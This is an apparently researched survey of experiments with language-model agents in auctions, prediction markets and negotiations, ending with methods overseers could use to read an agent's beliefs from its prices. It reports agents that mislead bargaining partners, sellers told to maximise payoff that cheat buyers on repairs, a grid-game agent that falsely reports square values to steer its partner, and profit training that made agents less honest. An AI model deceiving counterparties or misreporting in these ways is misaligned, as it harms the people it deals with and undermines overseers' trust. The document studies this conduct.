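Experimental auctions make the causes easier to separate because there are no trading costs and the researchers know exactly how good each bidder's information is. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had copies of GPT-4o bid against each other for a prize that was worth the same to all of them, between $20 and $29. Each bidder saw an estimate of the prize's value with a random error of up to $20 in either direction. The highest bidder won and paid its own bid in some auctions and the second-highest bid in others.

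| Number of bidders | Winner's average profit when paying its own bid | Share of those winners who made money | Winner's average profit when paying the second-highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | +$1.30 |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | +$0.07 |
| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 |

Losses grew with the number of bidders, as expected from the winner's curse. With errors of this size, the highest of four estimates is $12 too high on average, and the highest of seven is $15 too high. When winners paid their own bids, the average winning bid was about $9 below the highest estimate, however many bidders there were. The bidders lowered their bids to allow for error, but they didn't lower them further when they had more rivals.

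The winner's curse explains only part of the loss. With seven bidders, the average winning bid was about $30, which is more than the prize could be worth. The instructions stated the range of values, so even a bidder that ignored what winning implied about the prize's value had no reason to bid more than $29. A bidder that never bid above $20 could not have lost money.

In second-price auctions where each bidder knew how much it valued the prize, the best strategy was to bid that amount, and 81% of GPT-4o's clearly wrong bids were too low. A general habit of overbidding therefore doesn't explain its losses against five or six rivals in the second-price version.

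People make the same kind of mistake. In an experiment by Kagel and Levin, winners lost about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven, but the design was different, so only the direction is comparable.

Shah and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons at length before it bids. When bidders knew their own values, its average error was below 1.4%. When they had only estimates of a shared value, its bids in first-price auctions deviated from the theoretical benchmark by 30%, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. Better reasoning helped, but the model still made substantial errors when it had to consider what winning revealed about the item's value. Much stronger models have since surpassed both.

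### Who is on the other side?

Polymarket publishes every trade and the account that made it, but not the owner's name. Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung used these records to study 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. According to the Jerusalem Post, they found that about 3% of traders caused most of the price movement towards the right answer and tended to react first to new information. Profit is a poor way to recognise these traders, because only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed real skill, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*.

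Even if only 3% of traders are skilled, they could account for more than 3% of an agent's trades, because some people trade far more than others. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups traders in Kalshi's election markets by how often they traded.

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of money traded | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
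| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Trading on Polymarket is similarly concentrated. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that 1% of its accounts make up 79.2% of the money traded. An agent should therefore estimate the informed share μ by counting tickets rather than people. But not all of the busiest traders are informed about the event. Some are probably dealers who earn the spread, and a return of 1.5% suggests a small advantage on each trade.

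Insiders are rarer but can be much more costly. In February 2026, six newly created Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million by betting that the United States would strike Iran by the end of the month. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) reports that the accounts bought some of their tickets for as little as 10 cents, and that one account made its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. An agent that valued the ticket at 15 cents and offered it at 17 would have lost 83 cents on each one it sold to that account. If it gained an average of 2 cents per ticket from ordinary buyers, it would need about 42 ordinary sales on similar events to recover the loss on one ticket.

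Mitts and Ofir searched two years of Polymarket trading for bets with suspicious size, timing and profits. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts says they found more than 210,000 such bets, which won nearly 70% of the time and made $143 million. The win rate is partly a result of the method because, as Nechepurenko points out, the search used profitability to identify suspicious bets. Wins were still far more common than in randomly shuffled data.

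Records of past skill won't reveal every insider. Three accounts made over $630,000 by betting on the fate of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before an American military operation in January 2026. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) notes that Gómez-Cram and colleagues' test of skill requires at least ten events, so the test labelled these accounts lucky. Public evidence strongly suggests that at least one belonged to someone whom authorities later charged over the use of classified information.

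The type of question is a better warning of inside information. *ForesightFlow* predicts it mainly in markets on military action, company announcements and regulatory decisions. Documented cases usually involve questions about whether something will happen by a certain date. But informed trading is hard to measure in any particular market. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) presents a method for calculating how much of a price's movement came before the public news. The method produced scores for only 88 of 12,708 markets in those three categories, and only 12 of those scores were stable when the assumed time of the news changed slightly.

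### Why equal forecasts don't mean equal profits

AI models are catching up with the best human forecasters. In *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professionals still beat the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, on 99 questions that both groups answered about events from January to May 2026. On a separate benchmark, ForecastBench, AI models have probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

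A trader has to beat the market price by more than its costs, which is a different test from matching an expert. *The Copier Line* compares 527 ForecastBench forecasters with the market prices they were shown, and finds that 442 scored worse than the prices and none demonstrably beat them. An agent that repeated the price would get a good score but have no reason to trade. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions, makes a related objection to the claim of parity. It argues that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even if the market is overreacting.

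In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions and nobody trades against anyone else's answer. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and an agent and its rival each have a separate clue that is right 80% of the time. They are equally good forecasters, so they would tie in a tournament. But if the agent posts its probability, 80% or 20%, as a single price at which it will buy or sell, the rival can infer the agent's clue from the price and combine it with its own.

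If the agent posts 80 cents and the rival's clue agrees, the ticket is worth 94 cents, so the rival buys. If the clues disagree, the ticket is worth 50 cents, so the rival sells. When the agent posts 20 cents, the rival sells if the clues agree and buys if they disagree. The clues agree 68% of the time, and the rival makes an average of 19 cents a ticket, even though the agent forecasts just as well as the rival does.

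Experiments have found the same gap between forecasting well and trading well. Wang and colleagues cite Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which leading models matched the accuracy of market prices but still lost money. They also cite *The Losing Winner* (Jang, Kim and Zhang, 2025), in which training an agent to predict more accurately could make its trading worse, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

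Zhang and colleagues also tested four later models, but for only three days and with simulated money. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% from five trades, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.1% from 46, and GLM-5 lost 4.1% from 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades there but gained 6.0% on Polymarket, where Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. Chance could easily produce differences of this size in three days. The simulation also filled every order at the displayed price, whether or not a real trader would have sold, so it left out the risk that the orders most likely to be filled are bad trades for the model.

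## What happens when AI agents bargain with better-informed parties?

An agent bargaining for a user often has no market price to consult, only its own estimate of what the deal is worth and whatever the other side tells it. In 2026, several research groups tested language models in this position. Models that knew more than the other side often got a worse price, but buyers did badly when the seller understood their needs better than they did.

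### An offer as half of a quote

A buyer's reservation price is the most it will pay, and a seller's is the least it will accept. For an agent trading a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, the natural reservation price is the agent's probability for the event. An offer to buy a van for $4,500 is a bid, and an offer to sell it for $5,500 is an ask.

Suppose an agent would pay up to $5,000 for the van, and the owner immediately accepts its offer of $4,500. The owner might have taken less, in which case the agent missed a better price but still gained $500. Or the owner might know that the gearbox is failing and the van is worth only $3,000, in which case the agent lost $1,500. Only the second case is adverse selection, because there the agent's reservation price was too high.

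Sellers face the same problem when the buyer is better informed. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) points out that when such a buyer accepts, the seller should raise their estimate of the item's quality, and therefore of what keeping it would have been worth. To limit this effect, the paper values the item in one argument as if the buyer had the most optimistic information possible.

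In most bargaining experiments, the agent lacks only the other side's reservation price or priorities. It may get a poor deal, but it can't lose money if it stays within its own limit.

### Informed agents that got worse prices

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model bargain over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a profitable deal was possible every time. An uninformed agent knew only the range containing the other side's limit.

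Standard theory predicts that an agent that knows both sides' limits will capture most of the gain from a deal if the other side knows only its own. The table shows the share each side got, averaged over 80 negotiations per condition.

| Model | Seller's share when both know | Seller's share when only the seller knows | Buyer's share when both know | Buyer's share when only the buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
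| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 29% | 52% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 28% | 56% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 33% | 53% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43% | 42% | 56% | 35% |

The informed agents did worse even though they misled the other side. GPT-5.2, a judge with access to both sides' limits, gave them average honesty scores between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. The uninformed agents scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments by honesty in almost the same order but classed more statements as outright lies.

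The prices explain why misleading the other side wasn't profitable. Uninformed agents opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of negotiations, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew the limits. For example, a buyer who knows only that the seller's limit for rice is between $1.20 and $2.10 might open at $1.30 when the true limit is $1.70. Uninformed agents then conceded more than they did when both limits were known, but their opening prices were so favorable to them that they still finished with the better price. Informed agents opened slightly less aggressively than usual and also conceded more.

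Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this ignorance to committing to a tough position. When they removed the messages and left only the prices, GPT-5.2's uninformed buyers lost about half their advantage, while its uninformed sellers kept most of theirs. The result may not carry over to other settings. An impossible opening price did little harm here because more rounds followed and a profitable deal always existed. Each model also bargained only with copies of itself, and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, didn't show the effect.

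### Knowing what the other side wants

A seller who knows that a buyer badly wants a black car could agree to black in return for a higher price. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether models make such exchanges. Copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour, delivery and warranty. Each agent had randomly drawn priorities, and some agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A score of 0 meant the outcome was no better for the agent than walking away, and 1 meant the agent got its ideal contract.

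| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. With 100 negotiations per condition, the buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller.

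In their written reasoning, informed agents identified the other side's main priorities with roughly 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation. But sellers mostly used this knowledge to give buyers what they wanted. When the two sides wanted different car models or interiors, sellers who gave way got almost the same price as sellers who got their own choice. The first price either side proposed predicted the final price much better than how much either side cared about price did.

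Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents state, before each offer, a concession and what they wanted in return. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient. Each agent could propose a sensible exchange, but the two agents' proposals were often incompatible.

### When information does lead to exploitation

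Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that a supplier could benefit from knowing the most a buyer could pay. They tested four conditions. The supplier had no information about the buyer in the first, a vague hint that the purchase was urgent in the second, and confirmation in the third that it was urgent and that there were no other suppliers. In the fourth, the supplier also knew the buyer's limit. The supplier made the first offer in each of up to ten rounds.

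The supplier's share of the gain was highest when it knew the purchaser's limit. In one set of negotiations, the item cost the supplier 40 and the purchaser would pay up to 120. The supplier got 56% of the gain, which means a price of about 85. In another set, with a cost of 70 and a limit of 150, it got 68%, which means a price of about 124.

Knowing about the urgency and the lack of alternatives was less useful. A vague hint about them slightly reduced the supplier's share in the first set of negotiations and increased it in the second. When both were confirmed, the two sides almost never reached a deal in the second set. But Huang and colleagues ran each condition only three times, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

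The suppliers who knew the limit opened high and conceded little, whereas Miceli-Barone and colleagues' informed agents made modest opening demands. The order of offers probably doesn't fully explain this difference, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues got similar results in preliminary tests where the two sides took turns. They also found that training could turn the same information into an advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit, then had it bargain against an untrained copy that didn't know its limit. Training the buyer lowered the average price by 45% of the available gain, and training the seller raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the second method, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer typically lost money.

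Training also made the agents less honest, although nothing in the reward referred to deception. Without messages, the trained buyers lost almost all of their price advantage. The trained sellers relied more on asking for high prices. Without messages, they still got higher prices when they made a deal, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%.

Experiments with newer models suggest that the number of chances to respond matters too. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one game, a buyer and seller bargained over a single item. When both knew each other's limits and could exchange only one offer and one answer, GPT-5.1 sellers kept 97% of the gain if they made the offer and 0.4% if they answered it. With six messages, they kept 75% if they started and 33% if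 they responded. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gain fairly evenly with six messages, but Grok 4.7 sellers still took 99% when they started. If only one side knew the other's limit, an informed agent that moved second could still get less than an uninformed one that moved first.

The detail of the information may also explain why Cosentino and colleagues' sellers, who had only a ranked list of priorities, gained nothing. In another of Erdogan and colleagues' games, two agents exchanged goods, and each knew either how the other ranked the goods or exactly how much the other valued them. With exact values, agents more often countered an offer with one that helped themselves but reduced the total gain. In markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to do this, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.63 such counteroffers per negotiation with rankings and 1.50 with exact values. The second agent's gain rose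 by 11 percentage points of the largest possible total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5 points.

More information can also stop trades. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. When the Claude Opus 5.5 agents knew only which buyers valued the item more and which sellers had lower costs, they achieved 95% of the possible gains. When they knew every exact value and cost, they achieved only 64%, because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less. Each side was holding out for a larger share, not protecting itself against hidden information about values or costs, since none was hidden.

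### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

Someone taking a car to a mechanic may not know whether it needs a cheap or an expensive repair. Economists call such services credence goods, because the customer has to rely on the seller's word. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), Erlei and Meub simulated these markets with GPT-5.1 in every role. These buyers could stay within their own price limit and still lose money, unlike a buyer who doesn't know a seller's lowest price.

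Each market had four sellers and four buyers. A buyer's problem was equally likely to be small or big, and only the seller could tell which. A treatment that cost the seller 2 solved only small problems, and one that cost 6 solved both kinds. The buyer gained 10 if the treatment worked and had to pay even if it didn't. Staying out of the market was worth 1.6.

In one version, buyers could check which treatment they had received, so the seller had to charge the matching price. A careful buyer can then predict the seller's choice from its profit on each treatment. Sellers with no stated goal charged an average of 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, making a profit of 2 on the cheap one and 1 on the expensive one. A seller who wants to maximise profit will always use the cheap treatment, which works half the time, so the buyer's expected gain is 5 − 4 = 1. All the buyers bought,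 although they should have stayed out.

When Erlei and Meub told sellers to maximise their own payoff, the sellers set average prices of 5 and 9 for the two treatments. They would make a profit of 3 on either, so they had nothing to gain from choosing the wrong one. A buyer could expect to gain 3 if the sellers were honest, yet no buyers entered. The buyers were lucky to stay out, because many of these sellers intended to cheat anyway. But they were not consistently suspicious, since they accepted lower prices from other sellers who had a clear reason to cheat.

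The buyers seem to have focused on the low prices and missed what the difference in profit revealed. Low prices do offer some protection, because even if a seller will always use the cheap treatment and charge the higher price, a buyer is better off entering when that price is 3 or less. In a 16-round version where buyers couldn't check the treatment, sellers told to maximise their own payoff cut their higher price to between 4 and 6. Almost every buyer bought from round 4 onwards, even though a price of 4 left an expected gain of only 1.

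Being able to recognise a seller who had cheated them didn't always help buyers either. The four buyers together earned an average of 55 over the 16 rounds when they could identify these sellers, and 160 when they couldn't. They would have earned 102 by staying out. With sellers who had no stated goal, buyers instead earned more when they could identify sellers (184) than when they couldn't (103).

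People cheat in these markets too, but less uniformly. In human experiments by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, sellers gave too little treatment to 73% of buyers with big problems, and to 53% when buyers could check the treatment. GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal did this nearly every time, whether or not buyers could check. Telling these sellers to care about fairness or the total payoff nearly eliminated this kind of cheating.

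In another example, from Huang and colleagues' paper, an agent exploited a partner that couldn't check its information. The two agents explored a grid for rewards, but only one could see the values of the squares, which it was supposed to report to the other. Over eight runs, 56% of the values it reported were false. It usually described a square worth 2 as worth 1, or the reverse, which steered the other agent towards the poorer squares and left the better ones for itself.

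### Marketplaces and real belongings

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, using invented data. Customers wanted particular dishes or services and amenities such as outdoor seating, and their agents could message businesses to ask about prices and other details. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when they were given the three best matches, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over those with better offers.

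For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded on their behalf for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market only for study. In two of these, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

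For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which were substantial differences given the median price of $12. A Haiku agent sold one broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who were represented once by each model preferred their results with Haiku. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher prices those sellers had requested in their interviews.

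These losses came from weaker bargaining rather than known differences in information. The owners knew the condition of their goods, but their agents knew only what they had learned in a short interview. Anthropic didn't report whether buyers' agents lowered their offers to allow for undisclosed faults. The traders were colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods, which probably discouraged misrepresentation.

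### Did any agent allow for what the other side knew?

None of these experiments shows an agent correctly lowering its estimate of an item because a better-informed party was willing to sell it. In most of them, the agent had no reason to, because the hidden information was about the other side's limit or priorities. Erlei and Meub's buyers had such a reason, as did the models that overbid in Shah and colleagues' auctions. A more direct test would vary how many owners need cash in Samuelson and Bazerman's company game and check whether the most an agent will bid rises with that number.

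An agent can also learn from a refusal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models over supply contracts. The buyer knew whether demand was high or low, and the seller thought the two equally likely. In theory, when the seller goes first, it should make an offer that only a high-demand buyer will accept. If the buyer refuses, the seller can infer that demand is low, and the two sides should agree in the next round.

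If we include negotiations in which the buyer went first, the theory predicts an average of 1.25 rounds, but the nine models averaged 2.98. The strongest model from each company averaged 3.25 rounds but achieved 99% of the possible gain before any losses from delay, compared with 91% for the weakest. Liang and Xu think the strongest models were searching for a good contract through repeated offers and rejections. That can work well when delay reduces the gain only slightly, but it differs from working out what the first refusal means.

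The weakest models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Newer models can make this mistake too. Erdogan and colleagues' Claude Sonnet 5 agents tried to accept a losing price in 9% of negotiations when they knew nothing about the other side's limit. In both studies, the losing side had the figures to calculate its loss, so an automatic profit check would catch these mistakes. But a $60 bid for the company would pass that check, because the check would use the agent's own estimate that the company is worth $75.

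## What can an overseer infer from an agent's spread?

An overseer who doesn't want to rely on an agent's own account of its beliefs can look at its prices. In the ideal case, one bid and one ask are enough to recover both the agent's probability and the share of its customers it thinks are informed. But an agent can arrive at the same two prices for several other reasons.

### Working back from the prices

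An agent that only breaks even gets its ask odds by multiplying its own odds by (1+μ)/(1−μ), and its bid odds by dividing by the same ratio. Multiplying the ask odds by the bid odds cancels the ratio, while dividing one by the other cancels the belief. If R is the ask odds divided by the bid odds, then:

belief odds = √(ask odds × bid odds)

μ = (√R − 1)/(√R + 1)

Quotes of 0.50 and 0.692 correspond to odds of 1 and 2.25. The geometric mean of these odds is 1.5, so the agent's belief is 0.6. The ratio of the odds, R, is 2.25 and its square root is 1.5, so the informed share μ is (1.5 − 1)/(1.5 + 1), or 0.2. For an agent that quotes 0.55 and 0.85 on whether a supplier will deliver on time, the same steps give a belief of 0.725, slightly above the midpoint, and an informed share of 37%.

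Even for a break-even agent, this μ depends on both how many customers are informed and how good their information is. The formulas also assume that uninformed customers are equally likely to buy and sell. In the earlier example of a team whose fans mostly want to buy, an agent with a belief of 0.6 and an informed share of 20% breaks even by buying at 0.429 and selling at 0.667. An overseer who didn't know about the fans would infer from these prices a belief of 0.55 and an informed share of 24%.

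Spreads in real markets are also hard to interpret. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, studied 600 markets on Polymarket. The median spread was about 4% of the price for tickets costing 40 to 60 cents, and 13% to 18% for tickets under 10 cents. If dealers only broke even, these figures would imply an informed share of about 2% for a 50-cent ticket and 3.4% to 4.7% for a five-cent one. Long shots may attract more informed traders, or dealers may have costs that don't shrink with the ticket's price.

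### Six agents with the same quotes

All the agents in this table would bid about 50 cents and ask about 69.

| Reason for the spread | Agent's probability | Share of customers it thinks are informed |
|---|---|---|
| It needs to break even | 60% | 20% |
| It adds a markup of nine or ten cents on each side | 60% | none |
| It dislikes risk | 60% | none |
| It dislikes risk and already owns 55 tickets | 70% | none |
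| Its belief is vague | a range from 50% to 69% | none |
| It doesn't want to reveal its probability | anything from 50% to 69% | none |

The two risk-averse agents quote prices for lots of 100 tickets. Both would risk $50 on a fair coin only if they could win at least $85, and their aversion to risk doesn't depend on their wealth. One of them already owns 55 tickets and would lose money if the event didn't happen, so it lowers both prices. An overseer using the formulas would put that agent's belief at 60% rather than 70%.

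Holdings can also push prices up, depending on how the agent is rewarded. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models traders that try to increase the current market value of what they own. Every owner gains on paper when the price rises, so simple learning programs can end up keeping the price above its justified level without communicating. An agent rewarded for the market value of its tickets may therefore have a reason to quote high that it wouldn't have if it were rewarded only when they settled.

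Learning dealers can charge markups without deciding to overcharge, as Colliard and colleagues showed. In *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, Han (2021) found that learning dealers could settle on wide spreads in a model with no informed traders. An overseer who applied the formula for μ to those spreads would still infer that some traders were informed.

### What happens after a trade

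An overseer can separate these causes by watching how prices move after each trade. *Estimating the Components of the Bid/Ask Spread* (Glosten and Harris, 1988) divided the spreads of New York Stock Exchange stocks into a lasting part, which comes from the information in trades, and a temporary part, which covers the dealer's costs and profit.

For 20 stocks, with 800 trades each, the temporary part averaged 2.4 cents a share on each side of the spread. The lasting part averaged 1.3 cents for every 1,000 shares in the trade. Information accounted for about a third of the spread on a trade of 1,000 shares and 85% on a trade of 10,000. In a larger sample of 250 stocks, the lasting part was smaller for companies with more outside shareholders, as expected if those shareholders mostly trade for reasons other than information.

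The effect of holdings is harder to separate from the effect of information. A dealer that has just sold may raise its prices because it learned something from the buyer or because it wants to buy the stock back. Huang and Stoll (1997), in *The Components of the Bid-Ask Spread*, distinguish the two using partly predictable trades. Suppose 70% of purchases are followed by a sale. The sale then reveals little because people expected it, but it changes the dealer's holdings as much as a surprise sale would. The response of prices to predictable trading therefore measures the effect of holdings, and any extra response to surprises measures the effect of information.

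According to the survey *Measuring market liquidity* (2011), Huang and Stoll's method attributed 61.8% of the spread on large stocks in 1992 to the cost of processing orders, 28.7% to the cost of holding inventory and 9.6% to the cost of trading with better-informed counterparties. The 61.8% would include any markup, because a markup affects prices temporarily, as a processing cost does.

Other methods give different answers. George, Kaul and Nimalendran (1991), in *Estimation of the Bid-Ask Spread and Its Components*, put the information part at 8% to 13% of the spread, compared with over 40% in earlier work, and found no evidence of a cost from holdings. *Decomposing the bid-ask spread in multi-dealer markets* finds that information is the largest part in the foreign exchange market, and suggests that dealers may accept unwanted holdings to keep their spreads narrow and attract informed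 orders. These studies cover different markets and periods, but the estimates also depend on their assumptions, which *Relation between Bid-Ask Spread, Impact and Volatility in Double Auction Markets* calls "drastic" for estimates of this kind.

Tickets allow a simpler check because they settle at $0 or $1, so the overseer can apply the formula for μ to payout rates instead of prices. Suppose an agent buys at 0.50 and sells at 0.692 on many events that it considers equally likely. If 64.7% of the tickets it sells and 55.1% of the tickets it buys pay out, the formula gives an actual informed share of 10%. The agent's prices implied 20%, so about half of its spread isn't covering losses to informed customers.

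This estimate doesn't depend on why the agent chose its prices, but it needs a lot of data. With 1,000 independent tickets settled on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the informed share would still run from about 6% to 14%.

### Counting trades instead

Easley and colleagues introduced the probability of informed trading, or PIN, in 1996. It uses the numbers of purchases and sales rather than prices. In the underlying model, uninformed customers place orders on both sides every day, while informed customers trade only when there is private news, and then all in the same direction. Suppose uninformed customers place 40 buy orders and 40 sell orders a day, and private news on 40% of days brings another 50 orders. An average day then has 100 orders, 20 of them informed, so PIN is 20%.

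The probability of informed trading (PIN) isn't calculated directly from the agent's markup, which makes it attractive to an overseer who suspects one. But a rush of bets from fans before a match would look like trading on private news.

Informed traders can also avoid detection by choosing when to trade. In *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015) tested several measures of adverse selection on trades that activist investors later disclosed to regulators. The activists knew their own plans, and prices rose on the days they bought, yet the measures showed less adverse selection on those days. PIN was among the measures that failed, according to Collin-Dufresne and Fos's 2012 working paper. The activists bought when trading was easy, and they often posted their own offers instead of accepting a dealer's price.

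An agent's spread has the same weakness, because it can reflect only the informed trading that the agent expects, and an informed customer who can wait will trade when the agent expects little of it.

Most of these methods also require knowing whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. When Dubach inferred this from Polymarket's public price feed, the answer matched the blockchain record only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Correcting the trade directions changed the sign of the measured trading cost in 67% of the busiest markets in one week and 50% in another. An overseer with access to the agent's records can avoid this problem.

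### When a rival knows more

The informed party may be another dealer rather than a customer. Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*, trained small neural networks to act as competing dealers in a simulated market. A hidden state either made buyers more common and pushed the price up, or made sellers more common and pushed it down. One dealer received a private signal about this state, and the others could learn about the state only from that dealer's public quotes and from price movements.

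The main experiment had three dealers and varied the accuracy of the signal. Oberle and colleagues trained the dealers ten times at each level of accuracy and tested each set over 1,000 trading sessions.

| Accuracy of the signal | Informed dealer's spread | Other dealers' average spread | Informed dealer's payoff | Other dealers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.56 | 2.62 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
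| 70% | 2.54 | 2.62 | 51.6 | 45.5 |
| 85% | 2.45 | 2.61 | 66.0 | 45.9 |
| 100% | 2.29 | 2.59 | 94.5 | 39.3 |

As the signal improved, the uninformed dealers' spread hardly changed. A statistical test showed that any change was smaller than half the smallest price step a dealer could choose. But these dealers increasingly skewed their quotes in the direction the informed dealer's quotes suggested, and the strength of the correlation between their skew and the hidden state rose from 0.05 to 0.24.

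Oberle and colleagues attribute the steady spread to two opposing pressures. A well-informed dealer avoids bad trades, which can leave more of them for its rivals and give them a reason to widen their spreads. But it also quotes more tightly, so a rival that widens loses more business. In the main experiment, background traders absorbed most of the bad trades. When the background traders could widen their quotes in response, the uninformed dealers received more bad trades, but their spread didn't widen. With few background traders, their spread narrowed.

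The size of a dealer's positions also affected its earnings. Oberle and colleagues replaced one uninformed dealer with a dealer that had first learned to trade without seeing its rivals' quotes. After further training, the replacement earned 12 to 25 more per session, mostly because it took much smaller positions. Reacting to an informed rival's quotes had apparently led the original dealers to take on more risk than the information was worth.

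These results don't contradict Glosten and Milgrom, because the informed dealer never trades against its rivals and the total amount of harmful trading is fixed. But if the results carry over to real markets, an overseer can't expect to learn from an agent's spread that a rival has better information. Oberle and colleagues suggest that regulators watch how profits are divided among dealers and how each dealer's trades turn out.

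### What to record

An overseer should therefore keep much more than the bid and ask. The following list is inferred from the finance research, since none of these studies used language models.

- **Each quote:** both prices, the number of tickets on offer, the expiry time, and who received it, including people who then declined to trade.
- **The agent's position:** its tickets, cash and other open offers at the moment it quoted, and how its owner rewards it.
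- **The inputs to the price:** the probability, informed share and markup that the agent's software used, if it calculates them separately.
- **Each trade:** who started it, its size, and the prices that rivals were offering.
- **What followed:** the agent's next quotes, outside prices at several fixed times after the trade, and the final payout.

The overseer should choose those fixed times in advance. *Measuring market liquidity* notes that a short wait may miss the reversal of a temporary price change, while a long one lets unrelated price movements obscure the reversal.

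### Changing one thing at a time

Records alone may not be enough to separate the causes, which often change together. For example, an agent may face more informed customers on the days it holds more tickets. But an overseer can change one circumstance while holding the others fixed, which is difficult to do in a stock market.

Feys (2026), in *Axiomatic Market Making*, supplies a formula that shows why this could work. Starting from eight assumptions about how a dealer should quote, Feys derives:

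midpoint = belief − g × variance × holdings

half the spread = variance × (h/trading rate + k × informed share)

The constants g, h and k measure the dealer's dislike of holdings, the cost of carrying them, and its losses to informed customers. An overseer can find g by changing only the holdings, because then only the midpoint moves. It can find h by changing only the trading rate, and k by changing only the informed share. Feys includes no term for a markup, assuming that competition removes it.

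In the earlier example, taking away the risk-averse agent's 55 tickets would move its quotes from 50 and 69 cents to about 61 and 78. The spread would shrink from 19 cents to 17, but R would stay at about 2.2. For tickets, then, R is a better measure of width than cents, at least for this kind of risk aversion.

Other changes should affect the width of the spread. The table gives the response theory predicts if each cause acts alone. Nobody appears to have run this set of tests on language-model agents.

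| Change | Protection from informed customers | Markup | Dislike of risk | Vague belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knows that its customers are uninformed | disappears | may grow | stays | stays |
| The lot shrinks from 100 tickets to one | stays | stays | nearly disappears | stays |
| A rival offers break-even prices | stays | shrinks | stays | stays |
| Chance picks the price and the side | disappears | disappears | stays | stays |

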